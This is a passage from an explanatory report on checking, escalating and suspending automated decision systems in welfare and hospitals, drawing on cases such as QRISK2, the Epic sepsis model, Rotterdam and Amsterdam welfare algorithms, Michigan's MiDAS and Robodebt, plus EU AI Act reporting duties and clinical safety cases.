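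The second official may also make mistakes, either by deferring to the first decision or by applying the same wrong rule. It helps if she does not know what the software recommended. Rotterdam did something similar when it used an algorithm to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023), the official who re-examines a claim does not know whether the algorithm or a random draw selected it. Withholding this information won't help if everyone has learned the same wrong rule, so someone from outside the office should check some of the cases.

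Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The city can reduce this burden by first checking records it already holds and writing to a household only when those records leave a question open. Amsterdam went further when it tested a model for screening welfare applications. Its experts re-investigated applications the model had flagged, but the results had no consequences for the applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

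### Control charts and the QRISK2 error

A control chart plots an error rate over time, with limits that show how much it would normally vary by chance. The limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the average, or p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) for an average error rate p and n checked cases a week. If the city checks 100 cases a week and 1 per cent are normally wrong, the upper limit is just under 4 per cent, so four errors in one week would trigger an alarm. The city would wait about seven weeks on average for an alarm if the true rate doubled, and would get a false alarm about once a year if the rate stayed the same.

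Some charts can help find errors without anyone having to establish the correct answers. A hospital can plot the daily number of sepsis warnings, or the share of patients whose blood count is missing. Such a chart could reveal a changed laboratory code within a day or two. But a bad flu season would also shift the numbers, so an unusual change is only a reason to investigate.

A control chart is much less useful when a system has been wrong from the start, because the error is already part of the average. This was probably true of QRISK2 in SystmOne, the patient record system made by the software company TPP. British family doctors use QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some medical codes had been left out and others were wrong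 because of mistakes in translating between two coding systems.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and scores since 2009 may have been inaccurate, according to a letter from NHS England in Pulse's *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*. The errors affected scores only when the software filled in details from the patient's record. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details got the correct score, as did anyone who used the online version.

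It would therefore have been fairly easy to check the calculator. Someone could have put the same few hundred patients through SystmOne and the online version and compared the scores, without waiting ten years to see who had a heart attack. TPP itself reported the problem to the national health IT body, according to Management in Practice, but NHS England did not explain in its letter how the company found it. Doctors' leaders said pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. TPP disabled it on the instructions of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

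TPP estimated that the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. Most of the changes were too small to affect treatment, and the MHRA (2016) considered the overall risk low. The main danger was to patients whose scores fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. At the time, the health service recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk above 10 per cent if lifestyle changes had not worked.

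Even a corrected score could not always show whether the original decision had been right. If a patient was already taking statins and the new score was below 10 per cent, the statins might have lowered it. NHS England advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let the patient decide whether to stop taking them.

### Comparing the Epic model's scores with patient records

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers outside the company then compared its scores with patients' records. Wong and colleagues report that several of these studies found the model poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Tuttle and colleagues report that results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing (0.5), to 0.83, which is good.

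One possible reason for the poor results is that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could be "predicting" something that staff already knew. Anyone checking such a model therefore has to ask whether its warning came before staff acted, as well as whether it was right.

Wong and colleagues made this check on the second version at four health systems. They used only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics or certain tests, a sign that they suspected sepsis. The model's accuracy fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When it correctly identified a patient, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system. These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether the warnings led to better treatment.

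The health systems also kept the first version running silently after they switched, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 7 to 14 per cent of the hospital visits that the first version flagged involved sepsis, compared with 13 to 26 per cent for the new one. The new version did better on every measure at every site. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

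The figures also depend on whether the hospital counts flagged visits or individual high scores. Only 2 to 4 per cent of the new version's high scores were followed by the onset of sepsis within four hours. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a hospital that switches between them could easily think its model has suddenly improved or deteriorated.

### Error rates by group in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

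Rotterdam's welfare algorithm scored each recipient using 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. Each year the city used the scores to choose about 1,000 of its 30,000 recipients for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Some investigations involved home visits, and small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large demands for repayment.

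The problems came to light through audits. The city's internal auditors reported in February 2021, at the request of a director in the welfare department, and the Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) followed in April. Both wanted the city to be more open about the algorithm and to show how it prevented bias. In *gekleurde technologie*, the court warned that the algorithm could give biased results, for instance because it used low literacy as a proxy variable, which can discriminate indirectly. The court also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

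Complaints would probably not have exposed the bias, because recipients could not tell what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The city stopped using the algorithm in 2021 and began choosing people at random. It started work on a replacement but had paused that work by the summer of 2023, according to a letter from Gemeente Rotterdam.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the algorithm and its code. The code included a test of whether some groups were over-represented among people with high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the test. The city's evaluation found that the algorithm was 50 per cent better than random selection. If random checks found problems in 10 of every 100 cases, for example, the algorithm would find them in 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated needlessly.

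The journalists also made two copies of the data, with everyone listed as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. This isolates the effect of gender from everything else in a person's record. They found that being a woman, being a parent, being young and speaking Dutch poorly each raised a person's score. But they could not tell whether the algorithm was wrong more often about these groups, because they did not have the investigation results for each group. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, the city had also trained the algorithm only on people it had previously investigated, so the training data did not represent all recipients.

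Amsterdam did have results for each group, but they were hard to interpret. The table compares applicants with and without Dutch nationality under the first version of the city's model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
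| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth, because the Dutch applicants it flagged were more likely to have done nothing that needed investigation. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam therefore had to decide which measure mattered most, and it chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

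The city adjusted the model, and in tests the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. It then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time, Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations without being much better at finding applications that needed them. The city abandoned it that November.

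Passing a fairness test before launch therefore did not guarantee that the model would be fair in use. Amsterdam also had no human screening to compare the model with during the trial, because the model had replaced all of it. The city could have kept a random tenth of applications under the old process.

Checking error rates by group takes far more cases than checking the overall rate. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the invented city's caseload, finding 980 of its cases means going through 19,600 cases. The office of 50 would need about 20 weeks to handle that many, so a fault could harm a small group for months before it appeared in the figures.

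### What override rates can reveal

Agencies often have data on how frequently staff reject a recommendation, and it is easy to collect. A sudden rise in rejections can be a useful warning, as it was at the Mayo Clinic when an isolation alert no longer matched the hospitals' masking policy.

A steady override rate is weak evidence that errors haven't increased. Suppose the city's software makes 1,000 recommendations a week, and the number of wrong ones rises from 10 to 20. If reviewers catch half of the wrong ones and also reject 50 correct ones each week, total overrides rise only from 55 to 60. Chance alone would commonly move the total by about seven, so this rise would be hard to detect.

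A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that staff accept whatever it recommends, and a high rate can mean that it is bad or that staff have stopped reading its warnings. To tell which, someone has to check a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. Staff can help by recording why they rejected a recommendation. Neither step will uncover a sepsis warning that the software failed to give, because the nurse has nothing to override.

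### Appeals and Michigan's fraud findings

Unlike override rates, appeals involve a judge or tribunal that has already looked for the correct answer. But they cover only the decisions that people challenge. A household that receives too much money is unlikely to appeal, and one that loses a little may decide it isn't worth the trouble. To appeal, people also need to know about the decision, understand it and act before the deadline.

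Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties, often without staff involvement. Appeals suggested that many of the fraud findings were wrong. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8 per cent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. In the year to September 2016, by comparison, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of all cases.

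The number of appeals was much less informative. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from those years, while 62,784 cases had no appeal, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). When the state reviewed the cases without an appeal, it reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). That is almost nine times the number that appeals had resolved. The auditor found that some people accused in 2014 could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly.

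The full review followed pressure from outside the agency. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that a first review, with the US Department of Labor, found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93 per cent. Congressman Sander Levin then called on the state to examine the cases that review had not covered, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

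The 93 per cent figure was often a poor guide to the remaining cases, because the first review had concentrated on those the software decided alone. In the final review, the state reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made entirely by software and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had been involved. The investigators may have prevented some errors, but they may also have received different kinds of cases. Either way, their involvement was a weak safeguard, because the state still reversed so many of those findings.

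According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A person could therefore still owe money after a reversal.

Many of the errors came from averaging wages. A woman might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other seven. If the agency spread her pay over all 13 weeks, she would seem to have earned $500 a week while claiming to be out of work. Averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in an interim review of cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Department of Labor later prohibited the practice. The agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures.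 Employers were often reluctant to do so, so some reversals reflect a lack of evidence rather than proof of innocence.

The agency's accounts contained another warning. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Real fraud or higher penalties could explain some of the growth, but a fiftyfold increase should have led someone to review a few of the case files.

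An agency should track both the number of appeals it receives and the share that succeed, and compare these figures with those for other kinds of decision. It should also contact a random sample of people who did not appeal. The success rate of appeals can exaggerate the error rate because the people who appeal may have the strongest cases, and hearings often bring out facts that the agency never had.

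### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Cities and hospitals now have more rules about checking algorithms, but they do not always follow them. In Utrecht, staff do not always follow the city's rules for using algorithms responsibly, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025). As a result, it is not always clear whether the city has done enough to reduce the risks.

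Sometimes a city does not know which systems it should be monitoring. A follow-up audit in Rotterdam identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, some of them very advanced, when the city's public register listed only 20 algorithms in total. Gemeente.nu described the audit's criticism as much lighter than in 2021, but the director of the Court of Audit still called internal oversight weak.

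Wong and colleagues write that American health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI evaluation programme, said in March 2026 that many health care providers had no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system. Without that link, a hospital cannot calculate an error rate for the system, even if staff report every event.

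MedStar Health plans to test its AI tools repeatedly instead of relying on staff to notice errors, according to Healthcare Innovation. It is basing this plan on a test from the Leapfrog Group, an American hospital-safety organization. The test checks whether prescribing software catches dangerous orders for invented patients. The testers know the correct answers in advance, so they can find missing warnings as well as false ones. MedStar's evaluations of software that drafts notes from medical appointments have already found several errors per appointment, including omissions of important information.

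## Who can question, override or stop a system

A control chart or a random check can reveal that software is making mistakes, but somebody still has to correct the decisions and, if necessary, switch the software off. The person who notices a problem often has no authority to do either. An escalation route should get the problem to someone who has that authority.

### From one output to a court

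The table sets out a possible route for the invented city's housing-benefit software. The city would choose most of the time limits itself, but the one-hour limit for suspension follows Virginia's playbook, and the limits in the last row are those that apply in England.

| Level | Trigger | Who has authority | Time limit | Usual failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override of one output | The recommendation conflicts with the evidence | The reviewer | Before the decision goes out | She doesn't notice the conflict |
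| Second review | The reviewer is unsure, or the household disputes the decision | A colleague who has not seen the recommendation | Five working days, with the benefit paid meanwhile | The colleague defers to the first decision |
| Local safety lead | An error could affect other cases | A named official with no targets for benefit savings | One working day | The official treats each report as a one-off |
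| Suspension | A confirmed fault, or too many errors in a check | The safety lead or the head of benefits, either acting alone | One hour | Nobody has prepared a way to work without the software |
| Notice to the supplier | The fault may lie in the software | The city's contract manager, who can demand a correction | 24 hours | The supplier blames the user and tells no other customer |
| Regulator | The event meets a legal reporting threshold | The regulator, who may order a correction or withdrawal | Set by law | Nobody recognizes the event as reportable |
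| Ombudsman or court | The city rejects a complaint, or its practice may be unlawful | An ombudsman can recommend a remedy; a court can order one | Normally 12 months for the ombudsman; at most three months for judicial review | The ruling comes late or covers only one household |

Overriding a recommendation has to be easy. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of explanation, a reviewer with twelve minutes for each case will usually accept it.

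A second reviewer needs some power as well as independence. According to the Public Law Project, the Post Office hired forensic accountants, Second Sight, to examine its Horizon system but dismissed the serious concerns they reported. In the invented city, the second reviewer's decision should therefore replace the first unless a manager gives written reasons for rejecting it.

The safety lead's job is to ask whether an error could have happened to anyone else. English hospitals have a similar post, the clinical safety officer, who is a trained clinician responsible for managing the risks of health software. A city would probably have to create the safety lead's post. The safety lead also needs the right to suspend the software without asking the manager who bought it.

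Courts can stop a whole system. In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private and family life. The ruling struck down the legislation behind the system and ended its use, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*. But a household that has lost its rent money can't wait for a court case, and few could afford one.

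People must be able to skip levels when they raise a concern. A nurse who thinks a sepsis alert has failed should call a doctor about her patient at once and report the software afterwards. A claimant should be able to complain directly to the safety lead, because the reviewer who made the mistake may be the least likely to notice it. Few people will report problems at any level unless the city protects those who do.

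### Whether people correct wrong recommendations

Questioning, overriding or stopping a system begins with a reviewer noticing that something is wrong. Recent experiments with doctors suggest that this step is unreliable.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions.

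*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, published in NEJM Clinician, reports a trial in which about 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Nobody had told the doctors to consult ChatGPT or follow its suggestions. Their training did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

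*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a later trial of a way to make doctors more careful. Researchers gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Unlike in the earlier trial, all the doctors received the flawed advice, and only one group received help in spotting it.

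As part of that help, the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, so they would know roughly how far to trust it. They also saw a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models from different families. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it.

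The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so it may be large or barely worth having. The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. I'd guess the traffic light matters more, since it shows a doctor which case to look at again.

Both trials used written cases, not real patients, and half of the recommendations in the second trial were wrong. Software in everyday use is wrong much less often, which may make its users less watchful. Newer models make different mistakes, but that matters little here because the researchers inserted the errors to test the doctors.

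Evidence about officials is less direct, though Michigan later reversed many of the fraud findings in which an investigator had been involved.

If recommendations are escalated only when a reviewer doubts them, second reviewers never see the errors that the first reviewer missed. Suppose 20 of the city's 1,000 weekly recommendations are wrong and the reviewers notice 10. The other 10 are accepted without a second review. If the city also sent a random tenth of the accepted recommendations for second review, about one of those 10 would be included each week. This would still miss most of the individual errors, but a repeated fault would soon turn up.

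The city's software could also have an independent check, like the traffic light's. It could compare the income it used with a second source, such as the previous month's figure, and warn the reviewer when the two differ widely. This would flag a yearly bonus read as monthly pay, for example. The comparison must use a different source or method, because a second program with the same fault would miss the error and falsely reassure the reviewer.

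### Telling the supplier and the regulator

A city that finds a fault should tell its supplier even if no law requires it, because other customers may have the same fault. Whether anyone must tell a regulator depends largely on whether the software is a medical device.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
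| US medical devices | Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| British medical devices | Manufacturer, to the MHRA | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; two for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

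The British deadlines have applied in England, Scotland and Wales since June 2025. Neither the American nor the British device rules would cover the housing-benefit score, whatever harm it did.

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. A city cannot avoid this category just by having a person make the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines from May 2026.

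Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use of the system. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

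*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of it. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

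The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, because a hurried repair could destroy evidence. Switching the software off does not destroy evidence if somebody keeps a copy of the version in use and its logs.

Besides injury, a serious incident can be a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the invented city were in the EU and its software selected foreign claimants unfairly, the incident would probably qualify. A misreading of bonuses that cost fifty households £300 each might not, although the city would still owe them the money.

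The European Commission is still working out how to apply these rules. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for authorities. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), harm counts under the draft even when it follows from a clinician's later decision. Otherwise, a provider could say that the doctor, not the software, had harmed the patient.

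Law firms disagree about a 24-hour limit in the draft guidance. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads it as the deployer's deadline for telling the provider. In *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), Freshfields reads it as the time after which a provider that has not replied counts as unreachable, so that the deployer takes over its reporting duties. A careful city would tell its provider within a day and prepare to report the incident itself if it got no reply within another day. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

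Providers of medical devices have a narrower duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. They have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. If the sepsis alert missed a dying patient, its maker would report to the device regulator. The maker would report under the AI Act if, for example, the alert unlawfully discriminated against patients of one ethnic group. This avoids duplicate reports, but the two kinds of failure may have the same cause, and the authorities would have to share information to find out.

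The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

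Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the amendment did not delay it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment delayed the rules that define them, so the article may have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Robodebt, the Dutch childcare scandal and Amsterdam

Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead despite many warnings. The government compared welfare claims with annual tax records, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and demanded repayment if the average exceeded what the person had declared. In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised colleagues that calculating debts this way might not be lawful. Another department, Human Services, started the scheme in 2015 without a change in the law.

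In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone did not prove that someone owed money. Human Services did not appeal, but it kept using averages. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other claimants could not easily learn about the ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported to the departments that April and recommended clearer communication and more help for claimants, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful.

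In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised the Australian government that Robodebt debts based only on averaged income were not lawful. The government stopped raising such debts that November, almost five years after the first legal warning, and in 2020 it promised refunds of A$721 million. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel individual debts but had no power to end the scheme. The government had that power, but it had included the money it expected from the scheme in its budget.

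The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud and forced them to repay large sums, and some lost their homes. Hirvonen describes how the authority used a discriminatory algorithm for years, although civil servants also took part in the decisions.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised its benefits managers that they had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The managers did not follow her advice. That August, the National Ombudsman publicly told the tax authority to compensate parents in the same group. The scandal kept growing, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Both warnings were based on what had happened to families who used one childminding agency. Somebody with wider authority needed to ask whether the tax authority was treating other families the same way, and whether its software was helping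 to select them.

The warnings about Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare-screening model, came from the city's own tests. The experiment began in 2021, according to a summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city used the Dutch register of algorithms to announce a pilot for April to July 2023. The model would use 15 pieces of data to label each application, an employee would check the label, and the city would decide at the end of the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

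The live test showed that the model was biased against women and performed little better, and city officials abandoned it in November 2023. By then, they had invested "a vast amount of time and money", according to MIT Technology Review.

Several things probably made it easier for Amsterdam to stop its project. The city had set an end date and promised a decision, so continuing required a new decision. It had decided beforehand which measure of fairness mattered most and collected the results needed to calculate it. The officials who received the bad news could end the project and return to the old way of screening applications. Australia had none of these advantages, and stopping Robodebt also meant admitting that the government had taken money unlawfully.

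Amsterdam's decision was also relatively easy, because the model did not work very well. It would have been harder if the model had been unfair to women but saved the city millions. The SyRI ruling and the childcare scandal may also have made Dutch officials more cautious than they had been a few years earlier.

### A suspension rule for the benefit-review score

The invented city could gain some of Amsterdam's advantages by writing a suspension rule before it needs one. The rule has to specify when to stop the software, how to work without it, and what to do about decisions already made.

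The city's reviewers decide 800 selected claims a month. Suppose an official who has not seen the software's estimates re-checks a random 200 of those decisions each month. If the city can tolerate an error rate of 1 per cent, the rule could require suspension when the official finds six or more wrong decisions. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, chance would cause an unnecessary suspension about once every five years. If it were 4 per cent, each monthly check would have about a four in five chance of triggering a suspension.

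A rise to 2 per cent would take an average of nearly five months to trigger the rule, so the city also needs to suspend the software as soon as anyone confirms a fault that could affect other households, even if few cases have been found. If nobody completes the monthly check, the software should stop until somebody does. Otherwise a manager could avoid a suspension by cancelling the check.

The misread bonuses show how much difference this might make. One reviewer approved fifty wrong cuts in five months. Suppose the city has eight reviewers and all approved wrong cuts at that rate, ten a month. Then 80 of the 800 monthly decisions, or 10 per cent, were wrong, and a sample of 200 would contain about 20 of them. The city would have stopped the software after the first monthly check, instead of making 400 wrong cuts worth £120,000 over five months.

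The city should set a separate limit in advance for differences between groups, as Amsterdam did. These differences take longer to measure, and some agencies lack the data to do so. According to the Public Law Project, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has admitted that its ability to monitor its models for bias is "limited" because it collects too little information on characteristics such as ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendment allows deployers to process sensitive data, with safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but does not require them to check for bias.

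During a suspension, the city should keep paying every household its current amount and choose claims for review at random. Suppose reviewers check 800 claims a month, and 12 per cent of the claims the software selects contain an overpayment, compared with 3 per cent of claims chosen at random. Without the software, they would find 24 overpayments a month instead of 96. If the average overpayment is £300, the city would miss £21,600 a month, some of which it could recover later. A manager who knows this figure in advance is less likely to assume that stopping the software would be a disaster.

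A hospital must have staff ready to make extra checks before it switches off its sepsis alert, because nurses would lose warnings that help some patients. If it has too few staff, it may be safer to keep a partly faulty alert running for a few hours and tell every nurse not to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

The city must then re-decide past cases, going back to the last test that showed the software read bonuses correctly, or to the launch if nobody ever tested this. The date the reviewer noticed the problem is irrelevant. The reviewers made 4,000 decisions over five months, and re-checking them at half an hour each would take eight people about six weeks. The city should start with households whose benefit it cut or stopped, restore their old payments immediately, and then work out what each should have received.

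The city should not wait for households to appeal before re-checking their cases, since most people wrongly accused of fraud in Michigan never appealed. If re-checking shows that a household received too little for some other reason, the city should correct that too.

One person should be able to stop the software, but restarting it should take two people, including someone from outside the benefits department. They would run the repaired version on the 400 wrong cuts and on a random sample of correct decisions, since a repair can introduce new errors. For the first month after the restart, a second reviewer would check every proposed cut before the household loses any money.

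## How a safety case is built

A suspension rule determines when a city or hospital must switch its software off. Before the software is used, someone also has to decide that it is safe enough, and a safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them.

Britain adopted safety cases in industries where one accident can kill many people. In July 1988, explosions and a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator be required to show the regulator how it controlled the major hazards on its platforms. According to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020), safety cases are now mandatory in British defence, nuclear power and rail. The English health service's standards also require them for health software.

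Safety cases suit automated decision systems because much of the danger depends on where people use them. A regulator could make every sepsis alert pass the same test without knowing that one hospital's laboratory is slow at night. The hospital knows this, so it has to make part of the safety argument itself.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim. The invented hospital might claim that its sepsis alert is acceptably safe, but nobody could test that claim without its context: the version of the alert, the wards that use it, the threshold that triggers it, and what nurses do when no warning appears. The hospital would need a separate case to use the alert on the maternity ward.

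The argument divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. After several steps, "the alert is safe" becomes "a warning reaches the nurse's screen within 15 minutes of the blood result", which the hospital can check in its computer logs. The hospital will also rely on some things without proving them, such as nurses continuing to examine patients every four hours, and a good case lists these as assumptions.

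Safety engineers call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence against the claim, such as a patient's death without a warning. Others cast doubt on the evidence for the claim, as when the hospital tested last year's version of the software. A defeater can also be a reason to think that sound evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, nurses who all pass a quiz about the alert may still not respond to it correctly during a night shift.

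Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram read from the top down. A rectangle at the top holds the main claim, called a goal. An arrow leads down to a parallelogram with the strategy, or way of dividing up the claim, and from there to rectangles with the smaller claims. Each branch should end in a circle that names a piece of evidence. Context sits to the side in a box with rounded ends, and assumptions and justifications sit in ovals marked A and J. A small diamond under a shape means that part still needs to be developed.

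For the sepsis alert, the parallelogram might read "argue over each hazard", with separate rectangles below it for missed cases, false alarms and delays. A reader can quickly spot a claim without evidence, because its rectangle has no circle beneath it. Judging from the diagram whether the evidence is any good is much harder. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds black squares where a further argument has to justify confidence, such as confidence in the training data.

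### The English standards, step by step

DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or practice that uses it. The two standards follow much the same steps. They date from 2009, and the current versions came out in 2018, when NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extended DCB0129 to medical devices. Care organizations must "have regard to" both standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

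The manufacturer and the hospital each appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England says the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and enough training in clinical risk management. The officer carries out or oversees the work and reviews the main documents. A family doctor's practice with nobody qualified may need help from the body that commissions its services or from its local network of practices.

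The officer then holds a hazard workshop. For the sepsis alert, this might bring together nurses, a doctor, an engineer and someone from the laboratory. They ask "what if?" about each of the product's functions. In functional failure analysis, one of the methods in the standards, they ask what would happen if a function did not work, worked when it should not, or worked at the wrong time. For an alert, those failures would be a missed case, a false alarm and a delayed warning. They could also use a fishbone diagram, another method in the standards, to work back from one bad outcome to its possible causes.

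Each hazard goes into the hazard log. The safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers shared patient records, describes a log kept in a spreadsheet, with a number, name and description for each hazard. For each one, the team considered the possible causes, the likely effects on patients, the measures that would reduce the risk, and what it would have to leave to the organizations implementing the standard.

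Some teams begin with an old log. The first draft for the *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019) adapted a log for transfers of care, and two clinical safety officers reviewed later drafts. Reusing a log saves time but can carry over whatever the earlier team missed.

The team rates the severity and likelihood of each hazard, chooses controls and then rates the hazard again to get the residual risk. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a clinical-safety consultancy, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that organizations fill these in very differently. If one hospital counts its nurses' routine checks as an existing control and another does not, the same alert will start with a lower risk rating at the first hospital, and the controls that both hospitals add will seem to reduce the risk less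 there.

The safety case report brings the argument and the evidence together. Organizations have to update it after launch, because they must keep a log of safety incidents and reassess risks as they find them.

### Risks that the supplier passes on

A supplier cannot control what happens in a hospital, so it hands some risks over to the hospital. The hospital should ask for the supplier's DCB0129 documents, make sure it understands them, and then carry out its own assessment under DCB0160.

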